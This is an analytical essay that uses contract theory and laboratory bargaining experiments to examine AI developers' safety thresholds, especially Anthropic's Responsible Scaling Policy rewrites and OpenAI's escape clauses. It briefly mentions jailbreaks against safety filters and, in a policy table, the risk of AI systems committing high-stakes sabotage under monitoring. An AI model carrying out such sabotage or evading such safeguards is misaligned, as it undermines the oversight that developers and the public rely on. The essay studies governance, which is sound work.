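The bargain at Alder concerned a danger named in the contract. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that a contract need not have a gap even for dangers that nobody can describe in advance. The parties may be unable to describe a future event but still able to foresee how it could affect their payoffs and roughly how likely each effect is. They can then sign a contract that leaves the description for later.

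In a simplified version, Alder and its customer agree that once a model exists, each will report what the danger is and what a delay would be worth to both firms. If the reports match, the contract sets a delay and a payment, even for a danger it never mentions. If they conflict, both firms suffer a penalty. Since both know the truth and each expects the other to report it, neither gains by lying.

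Hart and Moore replied in the same year that this depends on the parties being unable to renegotiate. The penalty has to hurt both firms, because a court can't tell which of them lied. Once the reports conflict, both firms would rather renegotiate than suffer the penalty, so they will, and a firm that foresees this has little reason to fear the penalty. In Hart and Moore's model, only one of many possible goods turns out to be the right one to trade. As the number of possible goods grows, the best contract the parties can write becomes hardly better than none.

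The reply supports the view that thresholds give way, since renegotiation defeats the elaborate contract as well as the simple one. AI adds a further difficulty because Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the true payoffs, but after an ambiguous test result, neither Alder nor its customer knows how dangerous the model is. And when the threshold is in a policy that Alder controls, there is no second party to contradict its report.

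### Exits written into the text

Developers have also written terms that let them relax their safeguards if competitors lack comparable ones. These escape clauses have become easier to use. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic foresaw a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help in the defense. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case public as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and a footnote barred the company from counting other firms' language models as part of the existing level of risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

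A week later METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, suggested a broader clause for developers in general. As Karnofsky quotes it, a developer might continue if the risks from others were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

In version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, Anthropic broadened its own clause for lowering its requirements in response to another developer. It was now enough for another developer to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its requirements, reasoning that its own models would add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation,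 but no longer had to consult a government first. The clause also moved from the main procedure for updating the policy to a footnote.

OpenAI adopted a clause of this kind in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High for a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm and Critical for an unprecedented kind of threat. If another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

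The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that level depends on the least careful rival. Suppose two developers have safeguards of strength 10 and a third has safeguards of strength 3. Both careful developers could move toward 3 while remaining above it. The condition on overall risk should limit how far they fall, although OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition. OpenAI also takes rivals into account in ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient.

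The stated reason for these clauses is that a safeguard achieves less when somebody else offers the same capability without it. None of them mentions lost revenue. In Alder's terms, a rival's release may both lower b, the value of the delay, and raise c, the cost. An outsider who sees only that the developer relaxed its safeguards can't tell which change mattered. The clauses are therefore good evidence that developers expect to relax thresholds under competition, but they reveal little about the motive.

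Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in 2026 without first invoking its escape clause. Karnofsky had considered waiting until the company needed the clause, but feared that other developers would conclude that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund argue that relying on such a clause also rewards a developer for claiming that its own contribution to the risk is small even when it isn't. Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026) explicitly makes delays depend on rivals. The company promises to delay its most capable models as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. In either case, a delay sets it back comparatively little.

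### The reason not to declare a crossing

A developer can avoid a costly consequence by concluding that its model has not crossed the threshold. It doesn't need to change any text or invoke any clause. OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes that judgment itself. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs test results as part of a "holistic judgment" and can ask for more research before it decides. The company's leadership then makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

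A simple calculation shows how cost affects such judgments. Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that the model has the dangerous capability. Declaring a crossing costs the developer C. If the model has the capability, staying silent costs the developer L in harm, exposure or legal penalties. A developer that cares only about these costs declares a crossing when qL is greater than C, or when q is greater than C/L. If L is 200 and delay costs Alder 50, Alder declares a crossing once q exceeds 25 percent. When the rival's release raises the cost of delay to 100, the effective threshold rises to 50 percent, although the written one is the same.

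Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, describes this pressure firsthand. He says staff knew that declaring certain thresholds crossed could be "extremely damaging to the company" and would, in his view, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. He was arguing for a policy without these consequences, which gave him a reason to emphasize the pressure, but admitting it was also awkward for his employer.

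Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to judge such a case from outside. In February 2026, as it became harder to rule out that a model could match an entry-level researcher, the company replaced that threshold with a more demanding one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It also dropped its promise that, once a model crossed the lower threshold, it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It has since reworded the new threshold twice. In July it specified that steady progress would not count as a crossing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's stated reason is that steady progress need not lead to the runaway acceleration it worries about. The larger rewrite had also been under way for a year. But a company that wanted to avoid declaring a crossing might have made the same changes.

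In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic counted unclear cases as crossings. This was a partial remedy because it lowered the probability at which the policy called for declaring a crossing. The rule worked only to the extent that the people judging the evidence were willing to find it insufficient to rule out a crossing.

### The price of changing the terms

The whole argument assumes that changing the terms does not harm later cooperation. In the contract between Alder and its customer, renegotiation improved the joint result by 26. If the quarrel over the payment led to shading that destroyed more than 26, the firms would do better to keep the ninety-day delay. A similar loss can protect a policy that Alder controls. Suppose that dropping the rule would cost Alder 60 in lost goodwill among staff, customers and regulators. Alder would then drop the rule only if the delay cost more than 60,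 so it would obey the rule at a cost of 50 and drop it at 100.

Changing the policy seems to have been difficult and to have damaged some people's trust. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. He says the idea that Anthropic could revise the text at any time does not describe what happened. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments. One commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the old promise, though Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a separate commentary, asks whether Anthropic had benefited from people's reactions to its promises. If it had, breaking them may make the next promise less useful to the company.

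The old policy also changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with stronger protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, than the company would otherwise have achieved. The work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. In his account, the policy worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable, but not when meeting them would have required something close to a pause. This contradicts the claim that a unilateral threshold has no effect, but it is what we would expect if thresholds hold only until the burden of meeting them becomes too great.

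OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a harder case for the view. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model designated Critical and needed stronger safeguards. The company's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, which it had said in 2025 it would do before any model reached Critical. But the recent breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had made silence riskier. In the calculation above, L had risen along with C, so a purely self-interested developer might have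 made the same announcement.

A developer's declaration that it had crossed a threshold would count more heavily against this view if the evidence was ambiguous, the consequence was expensive and outsiders were unlikely to find out. Suppose also that two developers have the same current rules, models and competitors, but one previously had a stricter rule. If that developer took more care without being paid to, this would count against the view too, because under the threat-point theory an old rule that no longer applies should make no difference.

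Lost cooperation after a change of terms would also be evidence, but it has two possible explanations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people enforce agreements informally, by criticizing those who break them or refusing to deal with them again. A customer may withdraw because it feels wronged, or only because it has learned that Alder's promises are unreliable. To separate the two, one would need partners who will never meet again and who still cooperate less after a change that both accepted. Such conditions are rare between companies but can be created in a laboratory, where Björn Bartling and Klaus Schmidt tested whether an initial contract affects renegotiation beyond its role as a threat point.

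## The view that thresholds should be written to be revised

Many people who write AI thresholds do not expect them to last. They see an early threshold as a guess about models nobody has built, so they think a good agreement should fix its aims and procedures and leave the capability levels open. On this view, a company that rewrites a threshold after a capability surprise may be using the agreement as intended. Anthropic adopted much of this approach on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

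### Why Anthropic stopped fixing levels in advance

When Anthropic announced the new version, it reviewed what it had hoped thresholds would achieve. It had wanted them to make its own staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, to prompt rivals to write similar policies, and to mark the points at which governments and the whole industry should act. Anthropic judged that the internal pressure had worked and that rivals had followed to some extent, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The thresholds had done much less to bring about joint action.

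One obstacle was what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model approaches a threshold without clearly passing it. Anthropic could turn on stricter safeguards as a precaution, as it did in May 2025, but a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to hold back. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed.

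Governments also moved slowly. Anthropic said that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. The safeguards that the old policy implied for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes its highest security standard for model weights, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. SL5 is a somewhat extreme example, because the standard Anthropic now recommends to the industry is roughly SL4, one level lower.

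Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that compliance was easy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky makes a more general argument against rigid rules. He wants a safety policy to reduce risk as much as possible relative to the commercial burden it imposes. A fixed commitment may push a company toward a safeguard that does little good, or toward one so burdensome that safety policies in general lose support. He argues that the less confident drafters are that they have found a good rule, the more flexibility they should keep. He applies this even to pauses. He thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, which depend on the political climate and on what evidence of danger other people would find convincing, but he doubts that he could specify them in advance.

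### What Anthropic kept, moved and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a table that separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. A shortened version follows.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as those of level 3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
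| Significantly helping expert-backed teams to make new and far more destructive weapons | Extend level 3 protections to more uses and propose policies for early detection | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers, probably with SL4 security |
| Opportunities for AI systems to commit high-stakes sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
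| Doubling the pace of AI progress | Carry out security research, log all critical development work, test models' tendencies and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that states and malicious insiders cannot misuse the models and that the models will not cause a catastrophe themselves |

Anthropic's firmest promise is to maintain the safeguards it already had. Its level 3 protections include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company may change the details of these protections only if the result is at least as robust. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures.

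For more capable models, Anthropic dropped the lists of required controls, which it had come to consider "overly rigid". The recommendations instead describe what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments. Until that happens, a "strong argument" has the weakness of any vague term in Hart and Moore's model.

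Uncertainty about where to set thresholds doesn't explain every omission. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. A company that doesn't know where to set a threshold could still name the risk and promise to watch for it.

Anthropic added two kinds of document to replace some of the lost detail. One is a Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months on its public models and on any internal models that pose significant additional risk. In it, the company must discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards meet the industry recommendation, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve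 the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that a reader can't properly judge its conclusions.

A Risk Report can also keep old terms visible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the policy had changed since the previous report, including two rewritten thresholds. Karnofsky noticed a similar effect after the company published a report on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. When staff considered granting an exemption or altering a filter, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This generally discouraged changes that increased risk, without ruling them out. This is one insider's recollection of a written term influencing people who were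 free to depart from it.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. Anthropic grades its own progress on them. They are not "hard commitments", but the company says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. In February 2026, it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside attacks on its biological weapons filters. This supports Karnofsky's belief that achievable goals motivate people, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a goal required it to delay a valuable model.

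Karnofsky thinks the old pairing of thresholds with required safeguards combined three jobs, which the new policy splits into separate documents. The recommendations describe what would keep risk low, the Risk Reports describe how much risk there is, and the Roadmap describes what Anthropic will work on next. Staff can then report a danger without automatically triggering a consequence that the company can't bear.

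### Leaving gaps and agreeing on principles

Contract theory offers some support for this approach. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that extra reference points can give the parties a reason to omit a clause even if writing it costs nothing. Suppose Alder's contract with its customer requires a ninety-day delay for virology, and the firms consider adding a thirty-day delay for chemistry. The new clause would prevent a quarrel over a model with dangerous chemistry skills. But if a model with dangerous hacking skills arrives instead, the customer can cite the virology clause and demand ninety days, while Alder can cite the chemistry clause and offer thirty.

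Let p be the probability of the chemistry danger and r the probability of the hacking danger. Say the clause prevents a loss of 10 if the chemistry danger arises, but adds 4 to the cost of the quarrel if the hacking danger arises. It is then worth adding only if

10p > 4r.

With these invented figures, the firms should leave chemistry out if hacking is more than two and a half times as likely. By not specifying controls for future levels, Anthropic could similarly keep people from applying a rule to a danger it doesn't fit. But Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart assume that two parties will negotiate over what the contract leaves out. Anthropic alone fills the gaps in its policy, so an omission may only delay a dispute until outsiders see what it chose.

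Leaving a gap does not settle what the parties may expect when they fill it. As a remedy, Oliver Hart and the lawyer David Frydlinger proposed in 2019 that partners in a long-term relationship write guiding principles into their contract and use them to settle matters that the other terms do not cover. The six principles are reciprocity, autonomy, honesty, loyalty, equity and integrity. Loyalty, for example, means giving the other party's interests the same weight as one's own, and autonomy means not using superior power to force a decision. In one of their cases, a health authority on Vancouver Island and a group of hospital doctors adopted such principles after years of conflict.

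The principles are meant to limit aggrievement by narrowing what each party can reasonably claim when circumstances change. In the earlier bargain between Alder and its customer, cutting the delay from ninety days to forty-five saved Alder 32 million dollars and cost the customer 6 million, so any payment between those figures would leave both firms better off. In Hart and Moore's model, the customer feels entitled to receive 32 million and Alder feels entitled to pay only 6 million. Their aggrievement therefore totals 26 million whatever payment they choose, and with θ at 0.5, they lose 13 million to shading.

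Now suppose the firms agreed at the start to share the gains from any change equitably, and that this rules out any payment below 17 or above 21. The gap between their claims falls to 4 and the loss to 2. Since the principle is not specific to virology or a number of days, it could help just as much with a danger that neither firm foresaw.

This works only if both firms interpret the principle in roughly the same way, which Hart and Moore doubted people would do with informal understandings about costs and values. Frydlinger and Hart answer that the parties should discuss the principles before they sign and keep talking afterward, so that their expectations stay close. The hospital doctors' experience is encouraging, but partners who put so much effort into a contract might have improved their relationship without the principles.

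Some of version 3.0 resembles these principles. For instance, Anthropic promises to be candid in its Risk Reports and to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This is similar to Frydlinger and Hart's principle of honesty. But Frydlinger and Hart had in mind partners who work out the principles together. Anthropic wrote its own, without employees, customers or the public agreeing on what would count as a fair revision, so there is less reason to expect the principles to prevent resentment.

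### Honesty and pressure

The main dispute about version 3.0 is whether Anthropic gave up something useful when it admitted it might not pause. Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had: keep the commitment and honor it, at the risk of falling behind; keep it and use the escape clause when the time came; or drop it and explain why. They prefer the open admission to a promise the company would not keep.

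They also describe a downside of the admission. While the commitment stood, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators, and a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but still defends the release. This worries them less than it worries others, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

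They also note a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked similar ones. Now it starts from modest safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. With the same rivals, the two rules could lead to the same safeguards, but if Hart and Moore are right about reference points, people would react to them differently. Weaker safeguards used to be a departure that Anthropic had to justify, whereas the new policy allows them by default and makes stronger safeguards look like a favor.

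The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break a commitment. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he concludes that this leaves "no commitments, only statements of intent". The old commitments were soft, he says, but they were useful because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. He fears the company can now point to its rivals to justify almost any release. He also notes that Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold before any rival does, which the old escape clause did not allow for.

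Mowshowitz rejects the idea that version 3.0 is a natural extension of a policy that Anthropic always meant to revise. His objection exposes a weakness in the case for revisable thresholds. Uncertainty about where a threshold belongs is a reason to move it, but not by itself a reason to remove the consequence of crossing it. Alder could let its experts reset the virology score every six months and still promise a ninety-day delay whenever a model exceeds the current score. To justify dropping the delay as well, Alder would need a separate argument about the delay's drawbacks. Anthropic makes such an argument when it says that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers to set the pace, but this argument is about competition and would apply even if tests were perfectly accurate.

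Karnofsky replies that people should expect the first version of a new kind of policy to change dramatically, in its structure as well as its details. He thinks the old structure also made it harder to set priorities, because safety teams could not work toward both the most useful achievable goals and an ideal they had no realistic prospect of meeting. He concedes that it is "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap will influence the company as strongly as the threat of a delay. He accepts that the text does little to ensure that a Risk Report or Roadmap is any good, and hopes the quality of the first ones will put pressure on other companies.

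Williams and Freund suggest some firmer terms that would not require anyone to predict capabilities. Anthropic could promise a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or require its board to approve any release above a certain capability level. It could then keep revising its thresholds while outsiders had something definite to hold it to. They also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should do more to promote regulation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly answered this criticism in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he proposed legislation that would require testing and auditing and limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

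Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. On November 30, the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei called the resulting six-week delay to its next model "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Whether six weeks is an extended period is debatable. Two days later, Mowshowitz still called the safety standard that Anthropic hopes others will match "woefully inadequate" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

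### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. In line with this view, Anthropic changed the capability levels as it learned more. A model now also crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

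Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons became harder to meet in one way and easier in another. In February it covered models that could significantly help a team make such a weapon. By July a model had to be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. But the weapon now had to threaten only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far greater damage. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had rewritten the threshold could not tell whether it had become stricter.

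The procedures changed too, although a revisable agreement is supposed to keep them stable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must now disclose each redaction. But the company no longer promises to use separate internal reviewers, only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. It used to promise the unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to the rest, because some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely. Each change may be sensible, but Anthropic can revise the procedures as freely as the levels. More changes may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company was planning a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

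Karnofsky claims that people will report a danger more honestly when doing so burdens them less. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A similar declaration would have been much more burdensome under version 2.2, which required security against states. The timing fits Karnofsky's claim, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons not to understate a risk to investors.

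Five days earlier, METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of part of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

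## Do written terms still guide people who know they can be changed?

The argument over Anthropic's rewritten policy depends partly on whether a written term still influences people who know it can be changed. Economists have studied this in experiments where students trade an imaginary good for real money, and there is related evidence from tailors, pen wholesalers and corporate lenders. None of these studies involves AI, so any conclusion about thresholds is an inference.

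### Fixed prices and price ranges

*Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) reports the first direct test of Hart and Moore's claim that a contract determines what people feel entitled to. In each round, the computer randomly grouped two buyers with two sellers. The good was worth 140 points to a buyer and usually cost a seller 20 to make, but it had a 20 percent chance of costing 80. Before anyone knew the cost, each buyer chose between a fixed price and a price range. The sellers then competed for the contract in an auction that started at 35 and rose until one of them accepted. The auction set the final price if the buyer had chosen a fixed price, but only the minimum if the buyer had chosen a range, in which case the buyer could later pay anything from that minimum up to 140.

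Once the seller knew the cost and the price, he chose normal or low quality. Choosing low quality, the experiment's version of shading, reduced his payoff by 5 points and the buyer's by 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never do it. If all sellers cared only about money, buyers should always choose the price range, because it allows a trade even when the cost is high. A high cost made trade impossible under fixed prices, because the auction kept them far below 80.

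Sellers shaded much more often under a price range than under a fixed price. When the cost was low, they chose low quality in 6 percent of trades with a fixed price and 25 percent of trades with a range, even though buyers with a range paid them more. Buyers earned more on average with a fixed price, despite losing every high-cost trade. When the experimenters narrowed the range, shading fell, as Hart and Moore had predicted.

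### When the buyer can replace the contract

Nobody in that experiment could change a contract. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder added a version in which the buyer could discard the contract after learning the cost and set a new price. The buyer didn't need the seller's consent, which makes the arrangement more like a safety framework than a contract between two firms. The experimenters chose it as a severe test because a contract that is easy to change should be the least likely to serve as a reference point. The whole analysis, including the original version and one with informal announcements, covers 692 students.

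If being able to revise the contract made it meaningless, a seller with a fixed price of 38 might hope for 60, since the buyer was free to pay that much, and shade if the buyer paid less. The table shows the share of trades in which sellers shaded.

| | Fixed price | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost, buyer cannot revise | 6% | 23% |
| Low cost, buyer can revise | 6% | 13% |
| High cost, buyer can revise | 15% | 17% |
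| Buyer cuts the price below the agreed level | 52% | 55% |

Sellers with a fixed price shaded their performance no more often when the buyer could raise the price than when the buyer could not. Excluding the few contracts that buyers revised does not change this result. The written price still determined what sellers expected, even though the buyer was free to raise it.

Sellers' reaction to a revision depended on its purpose. When the cost was high, buyers replaced the fixed price 80 percent of the time because they could not trade otherwise. Sellers then shaded in 15 percent of cases, about as often as under a price range. When the cost was low, buyers revised only 9 percent of fixed prices, and more than half of those revisions raised the price. The rest, 4 percent of low-cost cases, lowered it, and 52 percent of the affected sellers shaded.

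The last figure comes from only about two dozen trades, and the buyers had little to gain. The average fixed price was 38.4 and a buyer could cut it to 35 at most, saving 3.4 points. Doing so raised the risk of low quality from 6 to 52 percent, an average loss of 0.46 × 40 = 18.4 points, so a typical buyer did worse by cutting the price. But if the contract price had been 60 and sellers had reacted no more strongly, a cut to 35 would have saved 25 points, more than the loss from lower quality. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that the temptation in their experiment was low. A developer that could release a valuable model several months earlier faces a much larger temptation, so the rarity of opportunistic revisions in the laboratory is weak evidence that developers will show the same restraint.

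Buyers earned more on average with a fixed price that they could revise when necessary (85.4 points) than with a price range (80.8). In low-cost rounds, they earned 99.0 with a fixed price and 91.7 with a range. In high-cost rounds, the range did better, 36.3 against 31.1, but only because a fifth of the buyers with a fixed price did not revise it and lost the trade. These results contradict the usual advice to write any foreseeable change into the contract at the start. Mentioning the higher prices in advance made sellers hope for them even when costs were low.

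The advantage came mostly at the sellers' expense. They earned 17.8 points under a fixed price and 21.3 under a range, while the two sides' combined earnings were similar, at 103.2 and 102.1. In AI, this would support writing a definite threshold and revising it for reasons that others accept, rather than writing a vague one that permits several responses from the start, but mainly as a way for the party that can revise the threshold to avoid resentment. The experiment had no equivalent of the public, so it doesn't show which kind of rule would be safer for them.

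With price ranges, the power to revise also reduced sellers' shading in low-cost rounds from 23 to 13 percent, even though buyers paid them less than before. Fehr and colleagues suggest that some sellers began judging the buyer by whether he respected the contract rather than by the price. An AI developer's employees and customers might similarly pay more attention to whether it rewrites its policy than to how it uses the discretion the policy gives it.

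### The same bargain with and without a contract

*Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) reports an experiment designed to separate a contract's effect as a threat point from any other influence it has on renegotiation.

A seller offered a buyer a price for delivering a good on Wednesday. The good was worth 100 to the buyer if it arrived on the right day and 50 if it didn't. Wednesday had a 40 percent chance of being the right day, and each of the other four working days had a 15 percent chance. Delivery on Wednesday cost the seller 20, while delivery on another day could cost anything from 0 to 40. If another day turned out to be right, the buyer could ask for a change, and the seller could agree at no extra charge or demand a markup on the original price. If the buyer rejected the markup, the seller delivered on Wednesday as agreed.

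Suppose a buyer and seller had agreed on a price of 60. If their talks failed, the seller would earn 40 and the buyer would lose 10. For every such pair, Bartling and Schmidt set up another pair with no contract and told them that the seller would get 40 and the buyer −10 if they failed to agree. Both pairs had the same choices and could gain the same amount from a deal. A purely selfish seller would demand a markup of 49 or 50 in either group.

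Bartling and Schmidt compared 276 negotiations that began with a contract and 276 that began without one. The contract reduced the average markup sellers asked for by 45 percent, from 27.0 to 14.9. About 21 percent of sellers with a contract changed the day for free, compared with 9 percent of those without one. Nearly all of the sellers who did so under a contract had costs no higher on the new day than on Wednesday, which fits Hart and Moore's idea that people want an objective reason for changing a price. Buyers with a contract were also less tolerant of markups. They rejected 10 of 171 markups of 25 or less, while buyers without one rejected 1 of 77.

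Differences between the sellers in the two groups explain only a small part of the gap. Buyers had rejected 12 percent of the initial price offers, which may have removed the greediest sellers from the contract group. Bartling and Schmidt therefore removed the highest 12 percent of markups from the other group, and its average markup was still 24.3.

Partners were anonymous and changed at random each round, so concern for a future relationship can't easily explain the result. Shading can't explain it either, because no one was able to shade. The contract affected what sellers asked for and what buyers would accept, which the threat-point theory cannot explain. But it had little effect on whether the parties moved the delivery to the better day, since buyers accepted about nine in ten markups with or without a contract. If a threshold works in the same way, the original ninety-day delay in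 Alder's contract might reduce what its customer demands for agreeing to forty-five days, without making the delay any longer. That would disappoint people who care about the safety testing and not the payment.

### Does the term need a market, or only consent?

Hart and Moore thought a contract becomes a strong reference point when competition has set its terms. In one check on their original experiment, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder replaced the auction with imposed prices taken from earlier auctions. Sellers then shaded considerably under fixed prices too, and fixed prices lost their advantage.

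Bartling and Schmidt pointed out that this check had removed both competition and agreement, because the sellers had neither competed for the price nor agreed to it. In their own main experiment, a single seller made the offer, so there was agreement without competition, and the contract still had a large effect. In another version, two sellers competed for the contract. The initial price fell from 64.3 to 24.8, and the winning sellers tried to recover the difference by demanding markups of about 35. Sellers who faced the same fallback without a contract demanded 40.0, so the contract reduced markups by about 12 percent. This reduction was smaller than in the main experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant when they allowed for how unequal the initial deal was, so it is not good evidence that competition weakens the effect. Competition clearly did not strengthen it,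 though. In the published version, *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2015) conclude that the effects don't depend on competition.

These experiments suggest that whether people consent to the terms matters more than whether there is a market. That is encouraging for thresholds that a developer negotiates with a single partner, where no market exists, but less so for safety frameworks, because a developer that announces its own thresholds is more like the experimenters who imposed a price.

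People also react to who chose the form of the agreement. *To Choose or Not to Choose* (Erlei and Reinhold, 2012) repeated the 2011 experiment with students at Clausthal University of Technology and got a different result. In low-cost rounds, sellers shaded in 32 percent of trades under fixed prices and 33 percent under ranges. In a second version, chance decided which kind of contract each buyer offered, and the rates fell to 15 and 22 percent.

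Erlei and Reinhold infer that sellers had been punishing buyers for choosing the fixed price, which left the seller with a small share of the gains. They call this a reciprocity effect. They also think that a buyer who chose a range seemed to be promising generosity, so a low price disappointed the seller more. In a questionnaire afterward, sellers said they would need about 20 points above the minimum to refrain from shading if the buyer had chosen the range, but only about 11 if it had been chosen by chance. With both effects taken into account, price ranges still led to more shading than fixed prices, but the reference-point effect was no larger than the other two.

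It is unclear why shading under fixed prices rose from 6 to 32 percent. The study had only 80 participants, mostly business or industrial engineering students, whereas the original excluded economics and psychology students. Buyers also didn't see running figures on which contract earned more, and the auctions for the two contracts ran at the same time. In the published 2016 version, Erlei and Reinhold report only "some evidence" of reference-point effects.

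A separate replication, *Contracts as reference points* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2021), was more favorable. It repeated two parts of the 2011 experiment, and *Contract breach with overconfident expectations* (Fischer and Grosch, 2025) cites it as a further demonstration that people break agreements less under rigid terms. The direction of the effect therefore has more support than its size. The Clausthal result also suggests that people may resent a developer's choice of policy, even if the developer follows it to the letter, when they know it could have chosen a stricter one.

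### Announcements and conversation

Informal messages can also influence expectations. In another version of the 2015 experiment, a buyer who chose a price range could attach a nonbinding message stating what he planned to pay if costs were low and if they were high. With this option available, shading under price ranges in low-cost rounds fell from 23 to 12 percent, which was still three times the rate under fixed prices. Buyers earned about as much from price ranges as from fixed prices.

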